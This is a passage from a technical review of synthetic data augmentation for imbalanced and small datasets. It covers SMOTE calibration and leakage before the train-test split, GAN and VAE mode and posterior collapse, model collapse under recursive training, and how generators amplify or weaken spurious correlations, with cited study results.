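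The average shift is predictable, so a practitioner can reverse it. In simulations, van den Goorbergh and colleagues removed it by refitting one constant on the original data. But SMOTE also tended to make predictions too extreme, and refitting a constant doesn't correct that.

The problem also affects models other than logistic regression. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained several kinds of model on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients. SMOTE lowered AUROC by 0.01 and duplication by 0.002. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by between 0.029 and 0.080, depending on the method. Neither study tested deep generators, but the formula applies to any method that changes the class proportions. It also applies to any detector of rare events, including a probe trained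 on a few positive examples and many negative ones.

### Oversampling before the split

Some of the most impressive results for oversampling come from researchers mistakenly oversampling before they set aside the test data, rather than afterwards and only on the training data. Some synthetic training rows then lie between a real training row and a real test row, and so reveal where the test row is. Other synthetic rows end up in the test set, close to the training rows that produced them. Both problems let a classifier do well by memorising the training data.

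Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, showed that applying SMOTE before the train-test split can inflate results. They generated 10,000 rows of random numbers and labelled a random 10% as positive. No classifier can predict these labels better than chance, yet the AUROC was 0.95 when SMOTE was applied before the split, compared with 0.48 when it was applied after the split and 0.49 without SMOTE.

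They then studied a public collection of 300 recordings of electrical activity in the uterus, 38 of them from women who later gave birth prematurely. Many studies had reported nearly perfect predictions from these recordings. Vandewiele and colleagues suspected that 11 of these studies had oversampled too early, and rebuilt their methods. When they reproduced the mistake, they came close to the published scores, which included AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99. When they did the same oversampling correctly, AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.62, not far from chance.

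*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) supports this diagnosis with a numerical check. It found that the published scores were inconsistent with five-fold cross-validation (using each fifth of the data once as the test set) on the original recordings.

Correct oversampling still helped a little, raising AUROC by 0.02 to 0.11 in all 11 reconstructions. But the classifiers started near chance, at 0.43 to 0.58. The reconstructions also all used the same 38 premature births, so the 11 gains aren't independent.

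A deep generator fitted before the split can leak information too, particularly if it memorises rows. Chereddy and Bolla appear to have trained their GAN on records they later used for testing.

### Diffusion, pretraining and very small tables

Newer generators imitate tables more closely. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) credit diffusion models with greater stability than older methods. TabDDPM, one of the first diffusion models for tables, adds Gaussian noise to numeric columns and random category changes to the others, then learns to undo both. TabSyn uses a VAE to turn each row of mixed data types into a numeric code, then runs the diffusion process on the codes, much like latent augmentation for images. Shi and colleagues warn that generated rows can still break obvious rules, such as by including negative ages or married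 children, and recommend checking the rows afterwards.

Li and colleagues tested several of these generators on eight small tables with 189 to 1,533 training rows, where augmentation should help most. They doubled each training set with synthetic rows and trained an XGBoost classifier on it. Their own generator, TAEGAN, is a GAN that first learns to fill in hidden parts of real rows. It raised AUROC on all eight tables, by 0.016 on average and by as much as 0.035. A different classification threshold cannot explain this gain, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. TabDDPM and TVAE raised AUROC by only about 0.002 on average, and the other three generators slightly lowered it.

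One of those three, a language-model method called REaLTabFormer, often produced the best synthetic rows for training a classifier without real data, but adding its rows to the real ones brought no average gain. Ravuri and Vinyals saw a similar mismatch on ImageNet.

TAEGAN's results are the strongest evidence here for using a deep generator on small tables, but Li and colleagues did not compare it with SMOTE or duplication. Seven of the eight test sets had about 350 rows or fewer, too few to measure a gain of 0.01 or 0.02 reliably on a single table. Some of the researchers work for a synthetic data company.

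Pretrained tabular models are another way to cope with a small table. TabPFN, for example, is trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables, then takes a user's labelled rows as input and predicts labels for new rows without further training. Its designers chose the rules that generate the artificial tables rather than fitting a model to the user's data, so the tables bring in outside assumptions and the information objection doesn't apply. Balancing doesn't seem to help such models either. Andersen and colleagues found no benefit from resampling in any family of models, including TabPFN, which they tested on one of their ten data sets.

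Somón Sánchez and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Class-Dependent Hybrid Data Augmentation for Multiclass Migraine Classification under Severe Class Imbalance*, studied 400 patients with seven types of migraine, the rarest with only 14 cases. Earlier work on these data reported accuracies of up to 99.7%, but applied SMOTE before splitting the data, which leaked test information into training. Without this leakage, the best earlier model had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each type) of 0.803. Part of the drop comes from the change of measure, since accuracy depends mostly on the common types.

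They then merged two migraine types with nearly identical symptoms and compared augmentation methods on eight classifiers. The average macro-F1 was 0.801 without augmentation, about 0.744 with SMOTE, 0.757 with TVAE and 0.815 with CTGAN. It reached 0.836 with the Gaussian copula, a much simpler statistical model combining each column's distribution with the correlations between columns. So some generators clearly beat SMOTE here. Somón Sánchez and Gutiérrez-Naranjo suggest that SMOTE placed many of its synthetic patients among those with other types of migraine.

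They also built a hybrid that uses the copula for classes with fewer than 29 patients and CTGAN for the rest. Fully balancing the classes would give the smallest class more than 13 synthetic patients for every real one, so they also tried doubling and quadrupling every class, which keeps the original proportions. The three versions averaged 0.841 to 0.845. The headline figure of 0.862 comes from choosing the best version separately for each classifier, which overstates the benefit.

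Most of the average gain came from classifiers that did poorly on real data alone. TabNet, the weakest, rose from 0.686 to 0.839 with the copula. The two strongest classifiers got worse with CTGAN or the copula. The best, FT-Transformer, improved from 0.896 to 0.914 with one version of the hybrid, but this difference is smaller than the variation between test folds. Merging the two similar types had already raised its score from 0.845 to 0.896 without any synthetic patients, although the merged model no longer distinguishes those types.

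## What happens when the generator misses part of the data?

When a generator fails to produce some kind of example, adding its output to the training set makes that kind a smaller share of the data. GANs tend to leave whole kinds out, while VAEs tend to blur them together. The damage falls mainly on small groups, so average scores can hide it.

### How a GAN can succeed while leaving things out

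Suppose a generator is perfect except that it never produces a subtype that makes up 5% of the data. A discriminator can exploit this gap only when it sees that subtype. Even the best possible discriminator, shown equal numbers of real and synthetic examples, is right only 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Producing the missing subtype would therefore improve the generator's training loss only slightly.

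Actual discriminators are weaker than this ideal one. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that a discriminator with $p$ parameters cannot reliably distinguish the true distribution from a fixed set of $m$ examples drawn from it, once $m$ reaches roughly

$$m \approx \frac{p \log (p/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage that any such discriminator can gain. A generator that produced only those $m$ images, over and over, would do almost as well in the game as one that had learned the whole distribution. Showing the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because its size sets the limit. A low GAN loss is therefore ambiguous. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the generator may be accurate, or the discriminator may be too weak to detect the difference.

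*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) adds another likely cause: GAN training can behave like minimising the reverse KL divergence. This measure penalises a generator heavily for producing implausible examples but only mildly for omitting real ones. Leaving out the 5% subtype adds only $-\log 0.95$, or about 0.05, to the divergence. A VAE's objective is closer to the ordinary KL divergence, which would be infinite if the model gave those examples zero probability.

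Small data sets make omissions more likely. A subtype with a 1% share is absent from 37% of random samples of 100, and no generator can learn it from those samples alone. If one or two examples do appear, the discriminator may memorise them, which gives the generator little information about how the subtype varies. Arora and colleagues also proved that a GAN's distance from its training data reflects its distance from the true distribution, when the discriminator measures both. But their proof requires more training examples than the discriminator has parameters, and a few hundred is far too few.

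### How a VAE fails

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) found evidence for the common belief that VAEs produce worse samples than GANs but are less prone to mode collapse. VAEs can still lose variety in other ways.

One way a VAE can lose rare features is by blurring them. If a photograph of a face with glasses and one without share a region of the latent space, the decoder minimises its squared error by producing the average, a face with faint glasses. When 95 faces without glasses share a region with five that have them, the glasses almost disappear from the average, even though the VAE encoded every example.

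Another failure is posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs the same distribution of codes, the prior, for every input. The codes then carry no information, and the decoder does not use them. *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (2019) says the usual warning sign is a KL term close to zero. It describes the problem as particularly common with text and reports that gradually raising the weight of the KL term during training is not enough to prevent it. Text decoders are vulnerable because they generate one word at a time. According to *Preventing Posterior Collapse with Levenshtein Variational Autoencoder* (2020), a powerful decoder of this kind can fit the data well without using the code.

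*Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks* (2020) notes that a collapsed VAE can still generate from the right distribution, so its samples may look fine. But adding noise to the code of a real example then produces an unrelated example instead of a variation on the original, and the label copied from the original may be wrong.

A common way to generate labelled examples is to supply the class as an extra input. Dang, Tran and Nguyen (2023) proved in *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* that, in a simple linear model, correlation between this extra input and the output can cause posterior collapse.

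Even when the codes are informative, sampling from the prior can produce codes in regions that contain no data, as happened with Chadebec and colleagues' discs and rings.

### Measuring what is missing

Nobody can look through a hundred thousand generated faces for repeats. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated variety from a much smaller sample, using the birthday paradox. Among only 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly above 50%. In general, if a generator produces $N$ distinct images equally often, the chance of a duplicate among $M$ samples is about

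$$1 - e^{-M^2/2N}.$$

Arora and Zhang generated batches of faces with DCGAN, an early GAN for images, trained on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. They used software to pick out the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, then checked those pairs by eye for near-duplicates. A batch of 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. They concluded that the GAN could produce fewer than $400^2$, or 160,000, distinct faces, which is less variety than in its training set. The duplicates didn't match any training photograph, so the GAN had not just memorised its data. When they enlarged the discriminator, variety grew roughly in proportion to its size before levelling off, much as the theory predicts.

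The same test on a different GAN, trained on CIFAR-10, gave results that varied widely by class. Duplicates became likely in batches of 50 cars or frogs, but only in batches of 500 birds or ships. Duplicates in a batch of 50 suggest about 2,500 distinct images, fewer than the 6,000 real images in each class. However, one image that appears very often can produce duplicates even if the rest are varied, and the VAE faces were too blurred for the test.

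The birthday test also can't identify what is missing. To find out, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, compared the area that each of 336 kinds of object covered in 10,000 real and 10,000 generated scenes, using a network that labels each pixel by kind of object. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences.

The network might have failed to recognise badly drawn people, so Bau and colleagues also took real photographs and searched for the closest match to each that the GAN's later layers could produce. The reconstructions left out large human figures and showed the scene as if nobody had been there.

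Precision and recall measure a generator's quality and variety separately. Precision is the share of generated examples that fall within the range of the real data, and recall is the share of real examples that fall within the range of the generated data. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) estimates each range by placing a sphere around every example's embedding, large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour.

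A generator that omits a 5% subtype and is otherwise perfect would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 95%, which looks excellent. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) therefore recommends calculating such measures separately for each subgroup. Here, the missing subtype would have a recall of zero. With only five real examples, however, recall for that subtype can change only in steps of 20 percentage points, which is enough to detect a complete omission but not a modest loss.

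### From 5% to 0.5%

Suppose a class has 100 real examples in three subtypes, A, B and C, and a practitioner adds 900 synthetic ones from a generator that never produces subtype C.

| Subtype | Real examples | Synthetic examples | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 663 | 70% | 73.3% |
| B | 25 | 237 | 25% | 26.2% |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5% | 0.5% |

All five real examples of subtype C remain, but they have a tenth of their former weight in the average loss. Suppose the classifier has to separate this class from another one, and two real examples of the other class lie close to the five of subtype C. With real data alone, five of the seven examples in that region, or 71%, belong to the first class. If the practitioner also enlarges the other class tenfold with an accurate generator, the region will contain about 20 examples of the other class and still only five of subtype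 C, so the first class's share will fall to about 20%. A classifier that fits these proportions will get subtype C wrong.

The overall score may still improve. If augmentation raises sensitivity from 80% to 86% on subtypes A and B but lowers it from 60% to zero on subtype C, sensitivity for the whole class rises from 79% to 81.7%.

### Errors on rare groups

van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023), in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, found a similar pattern in Mexican Covid-19 records. They trained one classifier on the real records and another only on synthetic records from CTGAN, using the same network design for both. The two did comparably well overall, but the synthetic-data classifier was less accurate on most of the minority groups. Its overall AUROC was also lower, at 0.87 instead of 0.93. This experiment shows the harm at its most severe, since augmentation would have kept the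 real records.

They then trained 20 CTGANs from different random starting points, trained a classifier on each one's output and averaged the predictions. This ensemble beat the real-data classifier on the minority groups, probably because different generators make different mistakes. Some of the improvement may come from averaging 20 classifiers, since their main comparison does not include a similar ensemble trained on real data.

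Generating many rare examples isn't enough if they look wrong. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) tested synthetic images in place of real ones, keeping the amount of training fixed. The synthetic images made the network worse at finding rivers, a rare class, even though many contained rivers. Their layouts varied usefully, but their textures weren't realistic enough, and the training procedure drew too many of them. The synthetic set had scored respectably on a standard measure of image quality.

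### Remedies and their limits

Truncation makes the generator miss even more of the data. It means drawing latent codes only from near the centre of the prior, as BigGAN-deep did, which raises precision but lowers recall.

Filtering can remove implausible or wrongly labelled examples, but it can't add a subtype the generator missed. A filter that favours typical examples will discard the rare ones first. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work showing that biased selection can speed up the loss of variety when models train repeatedly on their own output.

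Arora and colleagues found that a mixture of five GAN generators trained together improved a standard quality score on CIFAR-10. But when Arora and Zhang tested a mixture of three on faces, duplicates appeared in batches of about 400, as they had with a single generator.

A more direct remedy is to generate examples for each subgroup separately. In the example above, 45 accurate synthetic examples of subtype C among the 900 would restore its share to 5%. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, analyse this approach for two groups of people and two labels, measuring unfairness by the gap between the groups' true positive rates. They prove that, under certain conditions, making all four combinations of group and label equally common narrows this gap. Synthetic data approaches the result of perfect balancing only as the sample grows and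 the generator's error vanishes. They also note that exact balance may not give the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and propose choosing the amounts of synthetic data by testing on real data.

The smallest groups most need accurate generators but have the least data to train them. *MedEqualizer* (2025) augments any combination of gender, race and age with fewer than 150 patient records. For some of its generators, it trains a separate model on each such group's records alone. It also trains one CTGAN on all the records and uses it to generate records for the groups that need them, which lets small groups benefit from patterns in the rest of the data. Both approaches require knowing the subgroups in advance.

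*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) found that the benefit of synthetic data depends on the amount of real data. The study added 40,000 synthetic image slices, balanced across demographic groups, to real training sets of different sizes. It scored classifiers by the correlation between their predictions and the true labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 40,000 real slices, the score for the worst-served subgroup was 0.31, compared with 0.17 for a classifier trained on all 58,499 real slices alone. With only 500 real slices, adding the same synthetic slices hurt performance.

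Keeping all the real data ensures that the five examples of subtype C stay in the training set, but not that they have much influence. Giving each synthetic example a ninth of the weight of a real one would make the two sources count equally. Subtype C would then have 2.5% of the total weight, half its original share.

### Training on synthetic data again and again

These losses can compound when each new generator learns from the output of the last. Researchers call this decline model collapse, which is different from mode collapse within a single generator. The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024).

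In the simplest case, each generation fits a Gaussian to $n$ points, draws $n$ new points from it and discards the old ones. Each fit adds a random error to the mean, with an average variance of $\sigma^2/n$, and later fits don't correct it. With 100 points per generation, the mean's typical error reaches one standard deviation of the original data after 100 generations. Meanwhile, the fitted variance shrinks towards zero, so the points cluster more and more tightly around the wrong mean.

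Whether a model has collapsed depends partly on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. They point to an earlier version of Shumailov and colleagues' work, which repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on its own output. The model's error rose, then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This would count as collapse under some definitions but not others. Because developers don't throw away their real data, Schaeffer and colleagues consider the most catastrophic predictions unrealistic, but they take the loss of rare kinds of data seriously.

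Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with accumulating it. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories, with each model learning partly or wholly from stories generated by its predecessors. The error on real stories rose with each generation when synthetic stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. Accumulation also gave later models more data, but training on a larger set of purely synthetic stories did not stop the error from rising. Sampling at a lower temperature, which makes text more predictable, made the error rise faster.

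VAEs trained on faces did less well. When synthetic data replaced the real data, they ended up producing essentially one face. When synthetic data was added to the real data, the error rose much more slowly and the faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and other accessories disappeared. So keeping all the real data can limit the average error while rare features still vanish.

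Accumulating data doesn't always protect even the average. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) studied models that maximise the probability of all the data gathered so far. If that probability changes smoothly with the model's parameters and other conditions hold, the error stays small even as the share of real data approaches zero. The number of examples per generation only has to grow very slowly with the number of generations. But they also constructed models for which the first generation is excellent and the second has a substantial chance of failing, even with all the original data still in the training set.

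Synthetic data can also hurt a model in a single round of training. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) showed for a regression problem that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that rephrased versions of real text often helped language models, while newly generated textbook-style text often made them worse, especially when the dataset was small.

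Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, found the exact condition for repeated fitting of a Gaussian when data accumulate and nobody can tell the real points from the synthetic ones. Let $n_t$ be the number of points added in round $t$, $\alpha_t$ the synthetic share of them, and $N_{t+1}$ the total afterwards. The estimates converge to the truth if and only if

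$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty.$$

Each term is that round's fresh real data as a share of the whole collection. The condition holds if real data makes up a constant fraction of each batch, however small. If the batches are equal in size, it also holds when that fraction shrinks like $1/\log t$, but not when it shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$.

Convergence can still be impractically slow. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error of the estimated mean falls at the same rate as with real data alone. If 90% is synthetic, halving the error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99% it takes about $10^{15}$ times as much. When Turgeman and Tirer repeatedly trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, image quality also improved more slowly at higher synthetic shares.

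Someone with a small, fixed data set has no new real examples to add, so $\alpha_t = 1$ in every round. For the Gaussian, the expected squared error of the mean then stays between one and two times its value with the original real data. This limit applies to the mean of the whole distribution, and a rare subtype can disappear without moving that mean much.

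## When does augmentation strengthen a spurious correlation, and when does it weaken one?

A generator can keep every kind of example and still change how often features appear together. Photographs of cows usually show grass, so a classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass and then miss a cow on a beach. Synthetic images usually preserve such spurious correlations and sometimes strengthen them. They can weaken a correlation if someone identifies it and has the generator produce uncommon combinations, such as cows without grass.

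### Links that the generator copies or exaggerates

A generator that matched the training data perfectly would reproduce the correlation between cows and grass at its original strength. But generators tend to produce too few rare examples, such as cows without grass, so the correlation can get stronger.

Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020), in *Imperfect ImaGANation*, looked for this effect in faces. They collected 17,245 photographs of engineering professors at US universities, most of them white men, and trained several GANs on them. Crowdworkers who judged real and generated faces saw mostly feminine features in 20% of the real faces but only 6.67% of those from DCGAN. They judged 24% of the real faces to be non-white, compared with 1.33% of those from DCGAN and 11.33% of those from ProGAN, a newer model.

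These percentages come from only 50 real faces and 150 from each GAN. Jain and colleagues also ran a commercial gender classifier on 5,000 real faces and 5,000 from each of three GANs, and found a smaller drop. The classifier labelled 16.5% of the real faces as female, compared with 11.8% of DCGAN's. ProGAN's drop of 1.7 percentage points was not significant at the 5% level.

They did not train a classifier on the generated faces, but we can calculate the effect on a training set. Enlarging the real set tenfold with DCGAN faces would cut the share of women from 20% to 8% by the crowdworkers' figures, or from 16.5% to about 12% by the commercial classifier's. A model trained to recognise engineers would then be more likely to treat a woman's face as evidence against the label.

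Other generators exaggerate bias less. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) found in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* that generated faces kept the racial mix of the training data, but that truncation made the imbalance worse. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) reports small shifts in how often features appear, on one data set of faces and one of clothing. The shifts were larger for BigGAN and small diffusion models than for large diffusion models, despite similar image-quality scores. According to *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), changing the sampling settings of a trained diffusion model can also raise or lower the bias in its images. A good quality score doesn't rule out a shift, so a practitioner has to check for one by counting features in the generated images.

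Even counting how often an artifact appears in the images may not predict what a classifier will learn. In *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022) studied the dark frames around some skin photographs, which are more common with malignant lesions than benign ones. They examined 2,000 real images and 2,000 from each of two kinds of GAN. They then trained classifiers on the real images plus 15,000 synthetic malignant ones. To test the classifiers, they pasted frames onto the test images and counted how many predictions changed.

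| Source of images | Benign images with a frame | Malignant images with a frame | Predictions changed by a pasted frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 5.7% | 25.1% | 129 |
| One GAN for both classes | 8.4% | 36.5% | 223 |
| A separate GAN for each class | 7.8% | 38.1% | 59 |

Both GANs produced more frames in both classes. They also exaggerated the link in a way these percentages don't capture. The frames around benign lesions were always faint, and large dark ones appeared only around malignant lesions. Yet the classifier became more sensitive to frames with one GAN and less sensitive with the other. The counts are averages over five frames, and with real data alone they varied widely from frame to frame. Mikołajczyk and colleagues also chose the mixture of real and synthetic images that performed best, and other mixtures made the classifier more sensitive than real data alone.

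Both GANs also made rare features rarer. For example, short hairs appeared in about 5% of real images but at most 1% of synthetic ones. A GAN can therefore weaken a minor spurious correlation by accident while strengthening a major one.

Language models also copy spurious correlations. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) put biased example rows in a language model's prompt and asked the model for more rows. The bias carried over into the synthetic table and then, somewhat reduced, into classifiers trained on that table.

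### Features that the generator adds or removes

Some generators start from a real image and translate it into another style. CycleGAN, a well-known example, learns to do this without matched pairs of images. It trains one network $f_{a,b}$ to translate from style $a$ to style $b$ and another, $f_{b,a}$, to translate back. A discriminator checks whether the translated images resemble real images in style $b$, while a second loss penalises any difference between an image $x$ and its round-trip translation:

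$$\big| f_{b,a}(f_{a,b}(x)) - x \big|.$$

Suppose every real image in style $b$ shows a tumour. The discriminator can then easily identify a healthy translated scan as fake, so the first network can lower its loss by adding a tumour. The round-trip loss doesn't reliably prevent this, because the second network can remove the tumour when it translates the image back.

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) demonstrated this in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* by translating simulated brain scans from one type of MRI image to another. Half of the source images showed tumours. They trained 11 CycleGANs, varying the share of target images with tumours from 0% to 100%, and applied each to the same 300 test scans. As that share rose, a separate classifier found tumours in more of the translated scans. The classifier was only 80% accurate, but the paper's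 example images also show tumours vanishing at 0% and appearing in healthy brains at 100%.

A simpler method, which compares each translated pixel with the correct one, changed the diagnosis least. But it needs matched pairs of scans, and it could not reproduce tumours when its training set had none.

Cohen and colleagues warn doctors against diagnosing from translated images, but they explicitly do not discourage using them for augmentation. The risk in augmentation is a wrong label, because a healthy scan that gains a tumour in translation would still be labelled "healthy". If the two sets of images had the same share of tumours, training would no longer reward the model for adding or erasing them, but practitioners can match the sets only on features they know about.

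Jain and colleagues saw similar changes when they trained a CycleGAN to make celebrities look like engineering professors. The model added glasses, but also lightened the skin of non-white celebrities and made women's faces more masculine. They show selected examples and don't report how often these changes happened.

### Artefacts that give away the label

Generated images often contain subtle flaws, such as an unnatural texture. If a practitioner generates images for only one class, a classifier can learn to predict the label from these flaws.

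Suppose a training set has 1,000 real negatives and 100 real positives, and the practitioner balances it with 900 synthetic positives. Every synthetic image has an artefact that real images lack. A classifier that flags exactly the images with the artefact will catch 900 of the 1,000 positives in training, or 90%, with no false alarms. In use, all the images are real, so it will catch none. A validation set taken from the enlarged data would not expose the problem, because it would contain synthetic positives too.

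The classifier could still learn something from the 100 real positives. A formula from Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, shows how much the synthetic ones add. Let $f(x)$ be the probability density of real positives, $g(x)$ that of synthetic positives, and $\rho$ the number of synthetic positives per real one. If the classifier learns the training proportions exactly, the synthetic examples raise its log-odds that $x$ is positive by

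$$\log\!\left(1 + \rho\,\frac{g(x)}{f(x)}\right).$$

Here $\rho = 9$. With a perfect generator, $g = f$ and the increase is $\log 10$ for every image, as if each real positive had ten times its weight. If every synthetic image has the artefact, $g(x)$ is zero for any image without it, so the increase is $\log 1 = 0$ and the 900 synthetic positives don't change predictions about real images. An actual network may do worse than this ideal one, because detecting the artefact removes most of its training error, and the little that remains does little to teach it the real signs.

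Synthesising negatives as well makes the artefact less predictive of the label. It stops being predictive only if positives are as rare among the synthetic images as among the real ones, which would take 9,000 synthetic negatives and restore the original imbalance.

The shortcut also appears in practice. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) describes a classifier that learns new classes in stages, training on real images of the newest classes and only generated images of earlier ones. In tests, it tended to assign real images of earlier classes to the newest classes.

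Artefacts can also combine with an existing spurious correlation. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, give the example of photographs in which landbirds usually appear on land and waterbirds on water. Adding synthetic landbirds on water and waterbirds on land can balance the set, but a classifier can then learn that a bird on water is a landbird if the image looks synthetic and a waterbird if it looks real. Qraitem and colleagues prove that no added synthetic data can eliminate every such rule, because the real images keep their original imbalance.

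To fix this, they train the classifier on a balanced synthetic set first and then on the real images. They tested the method on a data set of birds and dogs with misleading backgrounds, using images from Stable Diffusion. The table gives accuracy on the combination of animal and background where the classifier does worst, averaged over several strengths of the spurious correlation.

| Training data | Worst-group accuracy |
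|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6% |
| Balanced synthetic images only | 51.2% |
| Real images mixed with a balanced synthetic set | 48.9% |
| Real images mixed with synthetic ones that fill the rare groups | 59.5% |
| Balanced synthetic images first, then real ones | 72.6% |

Mixing real and synthetic images still worked much better than using real images alone, so the artefacts here reduced the benefit but did not cancel it. Some of the benefit may have come from the extra data rather than the balance. On photographs of faces, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% with real images alone and 82.3% with the two-stage method. When Qraitem and colleagues gave the synthetic set the same bias as the real one, accuracy still rose to 69.6%, an increase nearly half as large as the full gain.

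*Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) warns that a classifier may learn signs of an image's source instead of signs of a tumour, and that this risk grows with the share of synthetic images. It also found that selecting the most typical-looking synthetic images does not guarantee better training data.

### Changing one attribute and keeping another

*Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, 2020) uses a GAN to weaken a correlation that the GAN has learned. In the paper's example, people photographed in hats often wear glasses too. In the latent space of a GAN trained on such photographs, moving a code in the direction that adds glasses also tends to add a hat. The method requires a direction that changes the glasses but not the hat.

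They began by decoding 10,000 random codes and labelling the resulting images with classifiers trained on real photographs. From these labels they fitted a linear score for each attribute in the latent space. Let $w_t$ be the direction, of length 1, in which the score for the target label (the hat) rises fastest. Let $w_g$ be the same for the protected attribute (the glasses), whose score is $w_g^\top z + b_g$. For each code $z$, they computed a partner

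$$z' = z - 2\,\frac{w_g^\top z + b_g}{1 - (w_g^\top w_t)^2}\,\big(w_g - (w_g^\top w_t)\,w_t\big).$$

The last bracket is the part of the glasses direction that does not affect the hat score. For example, if $w_t = (1, 0)$, $w_g = (0.6, 0.8)$, $b_g = 0$ and $z = (1, 1)$, the hat score is 1 and the glasses score is 1.4. The formula gives $z' = (1, -2.5)$, which has a glasses score of −1.4 and the same hat score of 1. Reflecting $z$ along the glasses direction would give $(-0.68, -1.24)$, which reverses the glasses score but also removes the hat.

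Both images in a pair get the hat label predicted for the first one. According to the scores, each label therefore appears equally often with and without glasses. Ramaswamy and colleagues generated 160,000 pairs and added them to 162,770 real celebrity photographs.

In their main experiment, the protected attribute was gender as annotators perceived it, and the targets were 26 other attributes, such as grey hair. The table gives the gap between men and women in the share of positive examples that the classifier missed. Average precision measures overall accuracy across all thresholds.

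| Target attributes | Gap, real only | Gap, augmented | Average precision, real only | Average precision, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 with consistent labels | 16.7 | 13.9 | 83.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 whose labels depended on gender | 25.7 | 23.4 | 78.6 | 77.8 |
| 6 with inconsistent labels | 21.5 | 16.5 | 66.3 | 65.2 |

The gap narrowed in every group, and precision fell slightly. But each gap has a margin of error of about 3.5 to 5 points, so the improvements are uncertain. A control experiment gives clearer evidence about the cause. When the researchers added only the images from the original codes, without their partners, the gap on the validation set was 19.7 points, compared with 16.1 for the full method. This made the classifier less fair than one trained on real photographs alone. The same GAN could therefore make the classifier more or less fair, depending on which codes the researchers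 decoded.

The method depends on outside knowledge. The photographs don't determine which of two correlated attributes a classifier should ignore, so Ramaswamy and colleagues had to choose and supply labels for both. They needed few gender labels. In a test on four target attributes, the gap was 11.1 points with 10 photographs labelled for gender and 9.6 points with all 162,770 labelled, a difference within the margin of error.

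The method worked best when the correlation was weak or moderate. In one experiment where 90% of the people with high cheekbones were of the same gender, augmentation slightly widened the gap, from 31.3 to 32.9 points. A simpler method, giving more weight to real photographs from the rarer groups, cut the average gap to 5.7 points, compared with 16.7 for the GAN method. But it lowered average precision from 81.5 to 79.6 and appeared to bias the classifier in the opposite direction.

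### What it takes to break a link

A generator can reliably break a spurious correlation only if someone specifies the correlation and either the data or the generator's pretraining includes examples that contradict it.

Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, selected chest X-rays to create a false link between a patient's sex and pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They tested what happens when a combination of sex and diagnosis is rare and when it is absent. They trained generators on these X-rays and added one synthetic image per real one, with the proportions of the combinations reversed.

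When 95% of the men in the training set were healthy and 95% of the women were ill, a classifier trained on the real X-rays had an AUROC of 0.818 on unbiased test images. Augmentation raised this to between 0.822 and 0.843, depending on the method. When all the men were healthy and all the women were ill, the AUROC was 0.503 without augmentation, which is no better than chance, and 0.527 with the method that had previously reached 0.843. In such a training set, the signs of fluid always occur with the signs of female sex, so the generator can't learn which of them to change to produce an ill man.

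*From Majority to Minority* (2024) used a diffusion model to generate images of skin lesions for patient groups with few images. The classifier improved significantly when the training set included just a few real images from the minority group. It improved less when the researchers trained on 1,228 images of lighter skin alone and tested on 291 of darker skin.

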